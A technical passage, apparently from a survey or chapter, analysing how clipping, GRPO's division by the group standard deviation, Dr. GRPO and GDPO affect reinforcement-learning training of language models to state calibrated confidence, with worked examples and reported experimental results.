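The difference between the two kinds of clipping matters less when reports are coarse. In *Rewarding Doubt*, for example, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a log score and ε = 0.001. The models stated their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, which the researchers divided by 10. The researchers also rescaled the score to run from −1 to 1, which does not change the best report.

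The paper describes clipping the confidence at both ends, which limits the reports. The formula in its appendix clips only the low end, so a wrong answer at full confidence would still earn the logarithm of 0, which is negative infinity. No rescaling could bring that up to −1, so the training presumably clipped both ends.

On their scale, reports of 9 and 10 are scored as confidences of 0.9 and 0.999. Reporting 10 has the higher expected score only when the model's chance of success, p, is above 0.978. Flooring the penalty at ln 0.001 instead of clipping the confidence would give the same threshold to three decimal places. Under either method, a model with a 0.97 chance of success should report 9.

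This design avoids the combined reward's conflict between good answers and predictable ones. The model first wrote an answer, and training then treated that answer as fixed and adjusted only the confidence. There was no task reward, and the model could not raise its score by answering badly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 63.1 percent of TriviaQA trivia questions correctly both before and after training. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.346 to 0.023. Its ranking score, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.59 to 0.86.

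A separate classifier trained on the model's internal activations was about as well calibrated on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019, but ranked answers less well, at 0.82. It also transferred less well to medical exam questions, where its ECE was 0.210. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' training reduced their model's ECE on those questions from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions, the training improved the model's ranking from 0.54 to 0.64 but left its ECE at about 0.29.

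### Clipping the total

Clipping the sum of the task reward and the score can do far more damage. In the running example, a right answer earns 2q − q², which is never negative, and a wrong one earns −q², which is never positive. If a developer sets negative totals to 0, every wrong answer earns 0 and the expected reward becomes p(2q − q²). The best report is then 1 for every p above zero, so the model is again rewarded for confident guessing even though the code still computes a Brier score.

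A negative floor helps only in part. Suppose the Brier weight is λ and the code replaces any total below −c with −c, where c is less than λ. An honest report has an expected reward of p − λp(1 − p) when the floor does not affect it. A report of 1 has p − c(1 − p), because a wrong answer now costs c instead of λ. The second is larger whenever

p > c/λ.

With λ = 1 and a floor of −0.5, every model with a success chance p above one half maximizes its expected reward by reporting 1. The floor changes the reward only for reports above √0.5, or about 0.71, but a model with p = 0.6 still gains by exaggerating its report to 1.

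Clipping the running example to the range from −1 to 1 changes nothing, because its totals already lie in that range. If a developer doubles the weight to λ = 2, a wrong answer can earn as little as −2 before clipping. Keeping the same clip then makes 1 the best report, instead of p, for every p between one half and 1.

A ceiling on the total has the opposite effect. If right answers can earn no more than 0.75, reporting above 0.5 doesn't increase the reward for a right answer but still increases the penalty for a wrong one. The best report is therefore never above 0.5, even when the probability of being right is higher.

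| Brier weight and clip | Best report at p = 0.3 | Best report at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, no clip or range −1 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| λ = 1, floor −0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| λ = 1, floor 0 | 1 | 1 |
| λ = 1, ceiling 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| λ = 2, range −1 to 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

Developers who need nonnegative rewards can instead add 1 to every total in the running example, which leaves the best report at p.

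### Clipping the policy ratio

Wu and colleagues and Bani-Harouni and colleagues used PPO, which normally includes a different kind of clipping. PPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes the *policy ratio*, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model produced the batch. If a token has a positive advantage and its ratio has risen above 1 + ε, PPO stops pushing the token's probability up. If the advantage is negative and the ratio has fallen below 1 − ε, PPO stops pushing the probability down. The clipping threshold ε applies to this ratio and is unrelated to the range of reports.

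This step does not change the reward, so the honest report still has the highest expected reward. But it changes the direction of the updates, which could in principle lead training to a different report. Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting a group's mean reward preserves the direction of the expected update for a fixed body of evidence, but their proof does not cover repeated updates with a clipped ratio.

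Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect on 10,000 synthetic yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of a yes. A minimal model learned to choose one of 99 probabilities for each category, using the log score as its reward. In one setting, it made a single update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. In the others, it made ten updates per batch, with a clipping threshold of 0.2 or an extremely tight 0.001.

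With PPO, the ECE was 0.005 for single updates and 0.008 for repeated updates at both clipping thresholds. Two methods that compare rewards within a group without dividing by the standard deviation had an ECE of 0.002 for single updates and at most 0.005 for repeated updates. The ratio clip therefore caused no measurable systematic bias, even at a threshold that made clipping frequent.

They found the same with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which predicted whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Training made eight clipped updates per batch, and the same three methods reached an ECE of 0.04 or less on unseen gene perturbations. Standard GRPO, which does divide by the standard deviation, produced badly overconfident forecasts in both experiments, and its error on the artificial questions was 0.239 with or without clipping. The model only forecast an outcome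 in both experiments, so neither tests ratio clipping when a model also chooses the answer.

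## Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation

In both of Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, standard GRPO produced badly overconfident forecasts, while three closely related methods did not. The cause is one division at the end of the advantage calculation. For each question, GRPO goes through four steps:

1. Sample a group of G responses from the model.
2. Compute a reward for each response, r₁ to r_G.
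3. Subtract the group's mean reward from every reward.
4. Divide the results by the group's standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

The advantage of response i is therefore

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The third step is *centring* and the fourth is *standardization*.

In the earlier group of four responses, all stated a confidence of 0.9 and three were right. Centring the rewards gives 0.45 for each right answer and −1.35 for the wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.78, gives advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. If all four had stated a confidence of 0.6, the centred rewards would have been 0.30 and −0.90 and the standard deviation 0.52, which gives the same advantages. A wrong answer earns a lower reward at a confidence of 0.9 than at 0.6, but the division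 removes this difference.

The same thing happens with graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 to one with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The gaps in the first group are ten times as large, yet after standardization both groups have advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

### Subtracting the mean

Centring is safe for honest reports. Each response contributes 1/G of the group's mean, so

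rᵢ − mean = (G − 1)/G × (rᵢ − average of the other rewards).

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use this identity to connect GRPO with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), a method that subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. The model samples the responses independently, so the average subtracted from response i's reward does not depend on what response i contains. Subtracting it shifts the reward of every response the model could have given by the same amount, so on average it does not change the update.

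Centring therefore multiplies the expected update by (G − 1)/G without changing its direction. With G = 32 responses per question, the factor is 31/32, so the expected update is about 3 percent smaller. Centring also makes training less noisy, because a response to an easy question no longer causes a large update merely by earning the reward that most responses earn.

The argument requires that a response's reward not depend on the other responses in its group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that centring changes the objective when rewards do depend on them, for instance when a response earns a bonus for differing from the others.

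### Forecasts that share an outcome

The standard deviation is harder to ignore because it can depend on the outcome. Suppose the model forecasts whether it will rain tomorrow, so that p is now the chance of rain and q is the reported chance. Every response in the group is scored against the same weather, so the divisor is the standard deviation of the group's rain scores if it rains and of its dry-day scores if it stays dry. These two values may be quite different.

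A group of two responses is enough to show the problem. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7, one response reports 0.69 and the other 0.71, and the reward is the Brier score.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for reporting 0.69 | −0.0961 | −0.4761 | −0.2101 |
| Score for reporting 0.71 | −0.0841 | −0.5041 | −0.2101 |
| Advantage of 0.71, centred only | 0.006 | −0.014 | 0 |
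| Advantage of 0.71, centred and divided | 1 | −1 | 0.4 |

Both reports are off by 0.01, so they should earn the same average reward. Centring alone keeps their averages equal, because the higher report gains 0.006 when it rains, seven times in ten, and loses 0.014 when it doesn't, three times in ten. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, and the higher report then earns more on average because rain is more likely than not.

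In a group of two, the higher report has an average advantage of 2p − 1, whatever the two numbers are. At p = 0.7, a report of 0.99 paired with an honest 0.7 therefore gets the same average advantage, 0.4, as a report of 0.71 paired with 0.69. Training on such groups pushes every forecast towards certainty in the more likely outcome.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) explained this in words in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. An overconfident forecaster collects many small gains and a few large losses, and it learns caution from the large losses. Dividing by the standard deviation of each question's rewards makes the gains and losses similar in size.

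Ye and colleagues give an argument that holds for any group size. Multiplying the score for rain by a positive number leaves the advantages unchanged as long as ε is negligible, because the standard deviation is multiplied by the same number. But doubling the Brier score for rain moves the best report at p = 0.7 from 0.7 to 0.82. Since the advantages are the same under the proper score and the improper one, standardized training cannot lead to the honest report under the first and to 0.82 under the second.

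### A target that moves

The *target* is the report that the average update currently favours. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the scores across the model's reports if the event happens, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it does not. Ye and colleagues prove that in large groups, with ε negligible, the target is

(p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

This is the earlier odds formula with weights of 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀. The target equals p only if the two spreads are equal.

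They are usually unequal once the reports have drawn together. Suppose the reports cluster tightly around some value q. Under the Brier score, a small change in the report changes the score in proportion to 1 − q if the event happens and to q if it does not. The two spreads have the same proportions, so

target odds = [p/(1 − p)] × [q/(1 − q)].

Other smooth, strictly proper rules give the same result because the curvature G″ multiplies both spreads and cancels. At p = 0.7, with honest reports clustered near 0.7, the odds change from 7/3 to 49/9, which puts the target at about 0.845. If the model's reports move toward that target, the target moves again.

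| Reports clustered near | Target with division (p = 0.7) | Target without division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.70 |
| 0.845 | 0.927 | 0.70 |
| 0.927 | 0.967 | 0.70 |

A model that starts out reporting 0.3 moves first towards 0.5, then towards 0.7, and then past it. Each time the cluster reaches the target, the target's odds rise by another factor of 7/3, so the target approaches 1. It also approaches 1 for every other p above one half, though more slowly when p is close to one half, and it approaches 0 for every p below one half.

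A cluster of honest reports stays where it is only when p = 0.5. Even then, if the reports happen to cluster around 0.6 instead, the target is also 0.6, so the average update does not move them back to 0.5.

The distortion is weaker when the reports are spread out. Bereket and Leskovec simulated groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with p = 0.7, using the log score. When the reports covered the whole range evenly, the standardized advantages were close to the true ones, because the rewards had the same standard deviation under both outcomes. When the reports were concentrated around 0.7, the advantages of overconfident reports were too high, and this bias was larger when the reports were already near 1. The Brier score showed a similar pattern. Training in large groups can therefore improve the forecasts at first and later make them overconfident.

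With more than two possible outcomes, the division multiplies each outcome's true probability by 1/(σ + ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores when that outcome happens, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The resulting target can be overconfident or can favour the wrong outcome. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the scores vary half as much when the first outcome happens as when either of the others does, the target is an overconfident 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. If they vary twice as much, the target is 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which wrongly gives the second outcome the highest probability. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is at least as sharp as the true distribution whenever more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

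The proof holds the evidence fixed, so it does not exactly describe agents whose searches turn up different articles. It also describes only the next update. Because the target changes with the model's current reports, no single scoring rule has it as its optimum.

### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic experiment comes close to the ideal case. With standardization, their minimal model ended up reporting 99 percent, the highest value available, for every category in which yes was the more likely answer, and 1 percent, the lowest, for every other category.

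The researchers drew the true probabilities uniformly from 0 to 1, so those above one half average about 0.75. Reporting 0.99 for all of them is about 0.24 too high on average, which is close to the measured expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.239.

The gene experiment used data from a large laboratory test called a CRISPR screen. Qwen3-4B trained on groups of four responses. The ranking scores measure how well the forecasts separate events that happened from those that did not.

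| Method | Synthetic, ECE | Synthetic, ranking | CRISPR, ECE | CRISPR, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

The first two rows differ only in the division, which RLOO and PPO also do without.

A developer who tracked only accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50 percent, would have missed the problem. All four methods scored 0.75 on the synthetic questions and 0.67 or 0.68 on the CRISPR screen. Rankings did get worse, because a model that reports 99 percent for both a 60 percent chance and a 90 percent chance no longer distinguishes them.

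The CRISPR comparison may exaggerate how poorly calibrated a careful developer's model would be after training with standard GRPO. For the other three methods, the researchers chose the version of the model with the highest reward on validation data. They evaluated standard GRPO at the same step to see where its predictions would end up, although its validation reward had begun to fall early in training. Stopping earlier would probably have given a better calibrated model.

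Turtel and colleagues had encountered this problem a few months earlier. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using the Brier score and groups of four. The share of its forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent was 39.3 percent with the division and 7.9 percent without it. With the division, many forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. An extreme forecast is not necessarily a mistake, since some events are nearly certain. But in one response the model wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1", when the chance that it was missing something should have kept the probability below 1.

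Removing the division caused some responses to switch between English and Chinese or become gibberish. The researchers added penalties for this and trained on another 100,000 generated questions. GRPO without the division then had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model and 0.043 for the market's prices.

Ye and colleagues ran the largest test, using GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, as a forecaster that searched the news. They trained it with and without the division for each of two rewards, the Brier score and a log score, and kept everything else the same within each pair. The table gives the results at step 39 on 3,188 forecasts. Squared error is on Brier's original scale, from 0 (perfect) to 2. For the log score, higher is better.

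| Reward and method | Squared error | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, with division | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier, without division | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log, with division | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log, without division | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's squared error was 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability would give an error of 0.771. Training on a proper score with the division therefore made the forecasts worse than the untrained model's, and about as bad as equal probabilities.

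Invalid forecasts received the worst possible score, which accounts for part of the gap in the Brier pair, but the gap remained significant among forecasts that were valid under both methods. On those forecasts, the two methods did not differ significantly in how often the top-ranked outcome happened (p = 0.099 for the Brier pair and 0.114 for the log pair). When the researchers split the squared error into parts, most of the added error came from worse calibration rather than from worse separation of likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The standardized models gave overconfident forecasts, as the theory predicts when likelier outcomes have smaller spreads.

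### Answers that are right or wrong separately

When a model answers a question instead of forecasting an event, a single group can contain both right and wrong answers. For example, one response may say that Ole Rømer died in 1710 and another that he died in 1711. The proof by Ye and colleagues assumes a shared outcome, so it does not cover this case. The argument below extends theirs and does not come from any of these papers.

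When the group is large and contains both right and wrong answers, its standard deviation depends on the question and on how the model tends to answer it, but hardly at all on whether one particular response is right. Right and wrong answers are therefore divided by the same number, so the two weights in the odds formula are equal. The honest report is still best, and the division only changes how much the question counts in training.

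When the task reward is 1 or 0 and a share s of the responses is right, the standard deviation is √(s(1 − s)), so dividing by it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that, with this division, GRPO in large groups maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √s over questions instead of the average of s. This function increases with s, so the best answer to each question is unchanged. Davis and Recht see no particular reason to prefer it over s itself.

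The running reward, a − (q − a)², changes the weights. A right answer scores 2q more than a wrong one at the same confidence, so a group that shares a confidence of q has a standard deviation of 2q√(s(1 − s)). With honest reports, this is 0.06 for a question the model gets right 10 percent of the time and 0.54 for one it gets right 90 percent of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the harder question nine times the weight of the easier one. Under the task reward alone, the two would have equal weight.

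Dividing by the standard deviation could help at low confidence, where the running reward gives the model little incentive to find a right answer. That weak incentive may be why some proper rewards lowered accuracy in training by Tan and colleagues. The division restores the incentive to the strength it has under the task reward alone, but it amplifies the noise from hard questions just as much.

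Reweighting questions preserves the incentive to report honestly only if the model can tell them apart. Suppose two equally common kinds of question look the same to the model, but it gets one kind right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. The honest report for both is 0.7. The standard deviations of their rewards are in a ratio of 0.3 to 0.5, so dividing by them gives the first kind more weight and raises the target to 0.75. Unlike the forecasting target, this one doesn't change with the reported confidence, because a higher confidence raises both standard deviations by the same factor.

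### Groups that are all right or all wrong

The full forecasting distortion returns when the responses in a group agree. Suppose the model gives the same answer every time it is asked for a particular obscure date of death, and is right on 70 percent of such questions. Each group is then entirely right or entirely wrong, and its responses differ only in their confidence. The confidence reports are therefore rewarded as a group of forecasts about tomorrow's rain would be. The model cannot distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, so the target confidence starts at 0.845 and moves towards 1.

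Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic experiment had this structure. Each question had one fixed answer, and the uncertainty came entirely from questions in the same category looking alike. The experiment did not test a model that also chose the answer, but the calculation for the reported probability is the same.

Groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect are common. Bay and Yearick note that if the responses are independent and each is correct with probability s, all G of them have the same outcome with probability sᴳ + (1 − s)ᴳ. At s = 0.95 and G = 8, this is 66 percent. Using the measured solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, they estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

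Under the task reward alone, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has identical rewards, so every advantage is zero. Adding a score for confidence makes the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their standard deviation scales those differences up to advantages of the usual size. Suppose reports vary around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The rewards then have a standard deviation of about 0.03 in an all-right group, 0.07 in an all-wrong group, and 0.64 in a mixed group with 70 percent right answers. Because the division uses these values, an all-right group has about 21 times as much weight as the mixed group in training the model's confidence reports.

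A minority of such groups can then dominate. Suppose that, among similar-looking questions, 80 percent of groups are mixed as above, 14 percent are all right and 6 percent are all wrong, so that 70 percent of answers are right overall. Weighting each group by one over its standard deviation gives a target of 0.82. If the reports rise to 0.82 with the same spread, the target rises to about 0.89.

Discarding these groups does not solve the problem. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same, and a developer might extend this to every group whose answers are all right or all wrong. But the remaining groups are not representative. If a model is right 95 percent of the time and each group has eight answers, only about 85 percent of the answers in the remaining groups are right. Training on those groups alone would teach the model to report 0.85, even without dividing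 by the standard deviation. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves a related result for rewards of 1 and 0. When training leaves out groups whose rewards are all the same, the advantages of the remaining responses are biased, and dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

The experiments on combined rewards do not show how much of this happens in practice, because several of them avoided the division. Damani and colleagues, citing Turtel and colleagues, removed it from GRPO because doing so might help the model learn from extreme miscalibration. Their ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question used in training is therefore evidence for the running reward with centred advantages, not for the same reward under standard GRPO. Tan and colleagues also left out the division, as did He and colleagues.

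### Doing without the division

The best-known version of GRPO without the division is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for reasons unrelated to calibration. They removed the division because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, which they called the *question-level difficulty bias*. They also removed a second division, by the length of each response, because it penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones.

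The choice seems to matter little for accuracy in small tests. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 80 steps on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.526 for standard GRPO and accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 for two runs of Dr. GRPO, a difference it describes as about the size of the variation between runs. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* found that graded rewards on open-ended tasks rose faster and peaked higher when training did not divide rewards by the group's standard deviation.

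The division can help with hard questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dropping it may hurt learning if the model needs to learn from problems where only one response is right. Bay and Yearick show that, for rewards of 1 and 0, the size of a question's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation with the division and to its square without it. A group of eight responses with one right answer therefore has an update 66 percent as large as an evenly split group's under standard GRPO, but only 44 percent as large under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. In their simulated training run on 6,000 problems, GRPO improved on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalled.

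A developer can bring advantages to a convenient size by dividing every reward by the same constant. This works like changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so the honest report still has the highest expected reward. In the rain example, dividing by 0.01 turns advantages of 0.006 and −0.014 into 0.6 and −1.4, which still average to zero at p = 0.7.

Computing one standard deviation for a whole batch of questions comes close to this. Liu and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages across a batch, whereas GRPO does so separately for each question. In a batch of several hundred unrelated questions, whether it rains tomorrow barely changes the divisor, so the scores for rain and no rain keep almost the same ratio.

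## Normalizing each term separately and scoring against the group

When a reward has several terms, leaving out the division can keep a model from learning one of them. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. After training with standard GRPO, 76 percent of its test responses had the correct format, compared with none after training without the division.

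They propose standardizing each term separately and then adding the results. Their method is called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), and it computes advantages in three steps:

1. For each term, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by the term's weight and add them up.
3. Standardize the sums across the whole batch of questions.

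The aim is to keep information that standard GRPO loses. Suppose a group has two responses and there are two rewards, each 1 or 0. If one response earns nothing and the other earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, and standard GRPO gives advantages of −1 and 1. If the better response earns only one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, but the advantages are still −1 and 1. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −2 and 2 in the first case and −1 and 1 in the second. (The paper's own figures are smaller because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

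*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for continuous rewards. If the other responses stay the same, a response's advantage under standard GRPO depends only on the sum of its rewards. The paper presents this as a defect, but a developer who adds up rewards has usually decided that responses with equal totals are equally good. When a Brier score is added to a task reward, the relative sizes of the two terms also make it worthwhile to give a better answer.

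GDPO can lose information too. Liu, Dong and colleagues consider three responses that each have a total reward of 1. The first term is 1, 1 and 0 for the three responses, and the second is 0, 0 and 1. Standard GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they claim that GDPO does not. But the standardized values are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 for the first term and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 for the second, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every response.

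### Reported gains

The table shows some results from Liu, Dong and colleagues, in percent. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems. On AIME and MATH, a second reward encouraged responses of at most 4,000 tokens.

| Model and test | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tool calling | Correct format | 76.3 | 80.7 |
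| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | Responses over the limit | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH | Accuracy | 94.1 | 93.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, CodeContests | Tests passed | 63.2 | 65.8 |

The largest gain in accuracy was on AIME, and it came mostly from avoiding a drop below the original model's accuracy. That model had solved 29.8 percent of the problems, though 91.5 percent of its responses were over the limit.

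The researchers also found that adjusting the weights had little effect when one reward was much easier to earn than the other. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how many responses were too long. Giving the length reward only for right answers worked better, and raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1 to 57.7 percent. Applying the same fix to a Brier score would remove the incentive to report probabilities truthfully. If only right answers receive a score, wrong answers go unpenalized at any stated confidence, so the best report is always 1.

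### GDPO and the running example

GDPO has ready-made versions for three widely used training libraries, so a developer could easily try it on a reward for stated probabilities. The calculation below does not come from any of these papers.

Suppose every response in a group reports the same probability q. Being right rather than wrong then changes the Brier score by 2q − 1, which is a loss when q is below 0.5. In the plain sum, the task reward turns this into a gain of 2q.

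Standardizing the Brier score removes the size of 2q − 1 and keeps only its sign. The standardized score therefore equals the standardized task reward when q is above 0.5 and is its negative when q is below 0.5. In the latter case, the two terms cancel if they have equal weights, which removes the incentive to answer correctly.

For example, if four responses all report 0.4 and one is right, the standardized task reward is 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. The standardized Brier score has the same values with opposite signs, so the two terms cancel and every advantage is zero. Without standardization, the terms sum to 0.64 for the right answer and −0.16 for each wrong one.

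The next table shows how much a right answer's advantage exceeds a wrong answer's when one response in four is right.

| Shared report | Plain sum, centred | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.31 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 4.62 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 4.62 |

A smaller weight on the Brier score restores some of the incentive. With a weight of λ, GDPO multiplies the task reward's incentive by 1 − λ when the shared confidence q is below 0.5 and by 1 + λ when q is above 0.5. The plain sum multiplies it by 1 + λ(2q − 1), which falls to 1 − λ only at q = 0. With λ above 1, GDPO would favour wrong answers on every question where q is below 0.5.

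Exact cancellation requires identical reports. This is plausible because stated confidences often take few values. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), the methods that relied on them produced only a handful of distinct levels. Even when reports vary somewhat, most of the task reward's incentive can cancel. For example, if 30 percent of the answers are right and the reports vary around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, unrelated to which answers are right, about 11 percent of that incentive remains.

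The problem would appear as calibration improved. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen 2.5 began with an average confidence of about 0.93 on mathematics problems that it solved 16 percent of the time. At that confidence, GDPO would double the incentive to answer correctly. Once the model had learned to report 0.16, the incentive would disappear, even though most of the problems were still unsolved.

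*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) justifies using GDPO by noting that when two rewards tend to move in opposite directions, their sum varies little, and dividing by its small standard deviation amplifies noise. This applies here because the task reward and the Brier score move in opposite directions at low confidence. GDPO avoids the small divisor, but it also removes the difference between right and wrong answers.

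GDPO does not fully preserve the incentive to report honestly either. As with standard GRPO, the honest report stays best in large groups with both right and wrong answers, but groups whose answers are all right or all wrong move reports away from the honest value. In the earlier example, where 70 percent of answers were right and 20 percent of groups were all right or all wrong, the target was 0.82 under standard GRPO. Under GDPO it is 0.78, and it rises to about 0.84 if the reports move to 0.78 with the same spread.

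A safer compromise is to standardize the task reward and centre the Brier score without dividing it by its standard deviation. The reported probability doesn't affect the task reward, so honest reporting stays optimal. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the standardized task reward gives right answers an advantage of at least 2, and a Brier score with a weight of 1 can reduce that advantage by at most 1.

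### What experiments have tried

Researchers have used GDPO for image captioning, visual reasoning and, in *MemCalib* (2026), an agent's use of its memory. No published experiment appears to apply it to a score for stated probabilities. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) standardizes the two terms separately but applies them to different tokens, which prevents the cancellation.

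In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and to report at each step its chance of finishing the task. Hathidara centred the task reward and the confidence reward separately, without standardizing either. This gives the same advantages as centring the sum of the two rewards, because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means.

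Across four versions of the confidence reward, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the agent still completed about 20 percent of its tasks. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it rarely succeeded. Its average confidence fell from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, a range in which GDPO with equal weights would have cancelled the incentive to succeed.

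### The group's success rate as a target

The reward can also compare a confidence report with the share of the group's answers that are right, instead of with the outcome of its own answer. Ma and colleagues include this share in their confidence reward because it varies less from one group to the next than a single outcome of 1 or 0.

It also changes what the report means. Suppose the model gives answer A to a question 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent of the time. A has a 0.9 chance of being right and B has a 0.1 chance. The average success rate is

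0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

Under a squared-error score against this rate, every response in a large group should report 0.58, the model's chance of success on the question, whichever answer it gives. That report would badly mislead a user who received answer B, which has a 0.1 chance of being correct.

The ECE would not show this, because answers reported at 0.58 are right 58 percent of the time. The difference appears in the expected Brier score, which is −0.09 for reporting 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, compared with −0.24 for reporting 0.58 every time.

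In small groups, a response's own outcome noticeably affects the group's success rate. With eight responses, the best reports are 0.62 for A and 0.52 for B. Excluding a response's own outcome from its target returns both to 0.58.

*CALIBER* (2026) recommends the group's success rate as the target for a confidence stated before answering, and the answer's own outcome as the target for a confidence about that answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that Ma and colleagues' method combines the two targets with equal weight. With squared error, equal weights would make the best reports 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, so the reports would rank the answers correctly but understate the difference between them.

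Hathidara instead used the success rate as a weight. One version of the reward scaled the Brier scores so that successes and failures counted equally within each group. If one attempt in six succeeds, its score counts five times as much as each failure's. The odds formula then implies that a model that cannot tell its successful attempts from its failed ones should report 0.5 for any task whose group contains both, whether success is rare or common.

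The trained agent's average confidence was nevertheless far below 0.5. A likely reason is that many groups contained no successes, and those groups push the reports towards 0. But the agent learned to rank its steps better. Among the first three steps of each attempt, steps from successful attempts had higher confidence than steps from failed ones 77 percent of the time, up from 69 percent before training.

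### When one response changes another's reward

Using the group's success rate makes each response's reward depend on the other responses. Centring is then no longer harmless, because a response that raises the others' rewards also raises the group mean that training subtracts from that response's own reward.

Gao and colleagues give the exact size of this effect. With centred advantages, the expected update follows a response's own reward plus α times its total effect on the rest of the group's rewards, where

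α = −1/(G − 1)

and G is the number of responses. To maximize the group's average reward, α would have to be +1. Subtracting the mean therefore reverses the sign of a response's effect on the others, and the response gains by making them score worse.

For example, suppose a group has two responses that each earn 0.8 for quality, and both earn a bonus of 1 if they differ. Two different answers earn 1.8 each, and two identical answers earn 0.8 each. The two rewards are equal in both cases, so every advantage is zero and the bonus has no effect. With four responses, a bonus for differing from each of the others keeps a third of its proper weight. With eight it keeps three sevenths, and the fraction stays below one half for any group size.

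Gao and colleagues' remedy, Team-GRPO, sets α to +1. It recomputes the group's rewards without each response in turn, then credits that response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. Removing a response from a group of two leaves only one, so in that case Team-GRPO also uses an estimate from other questions.

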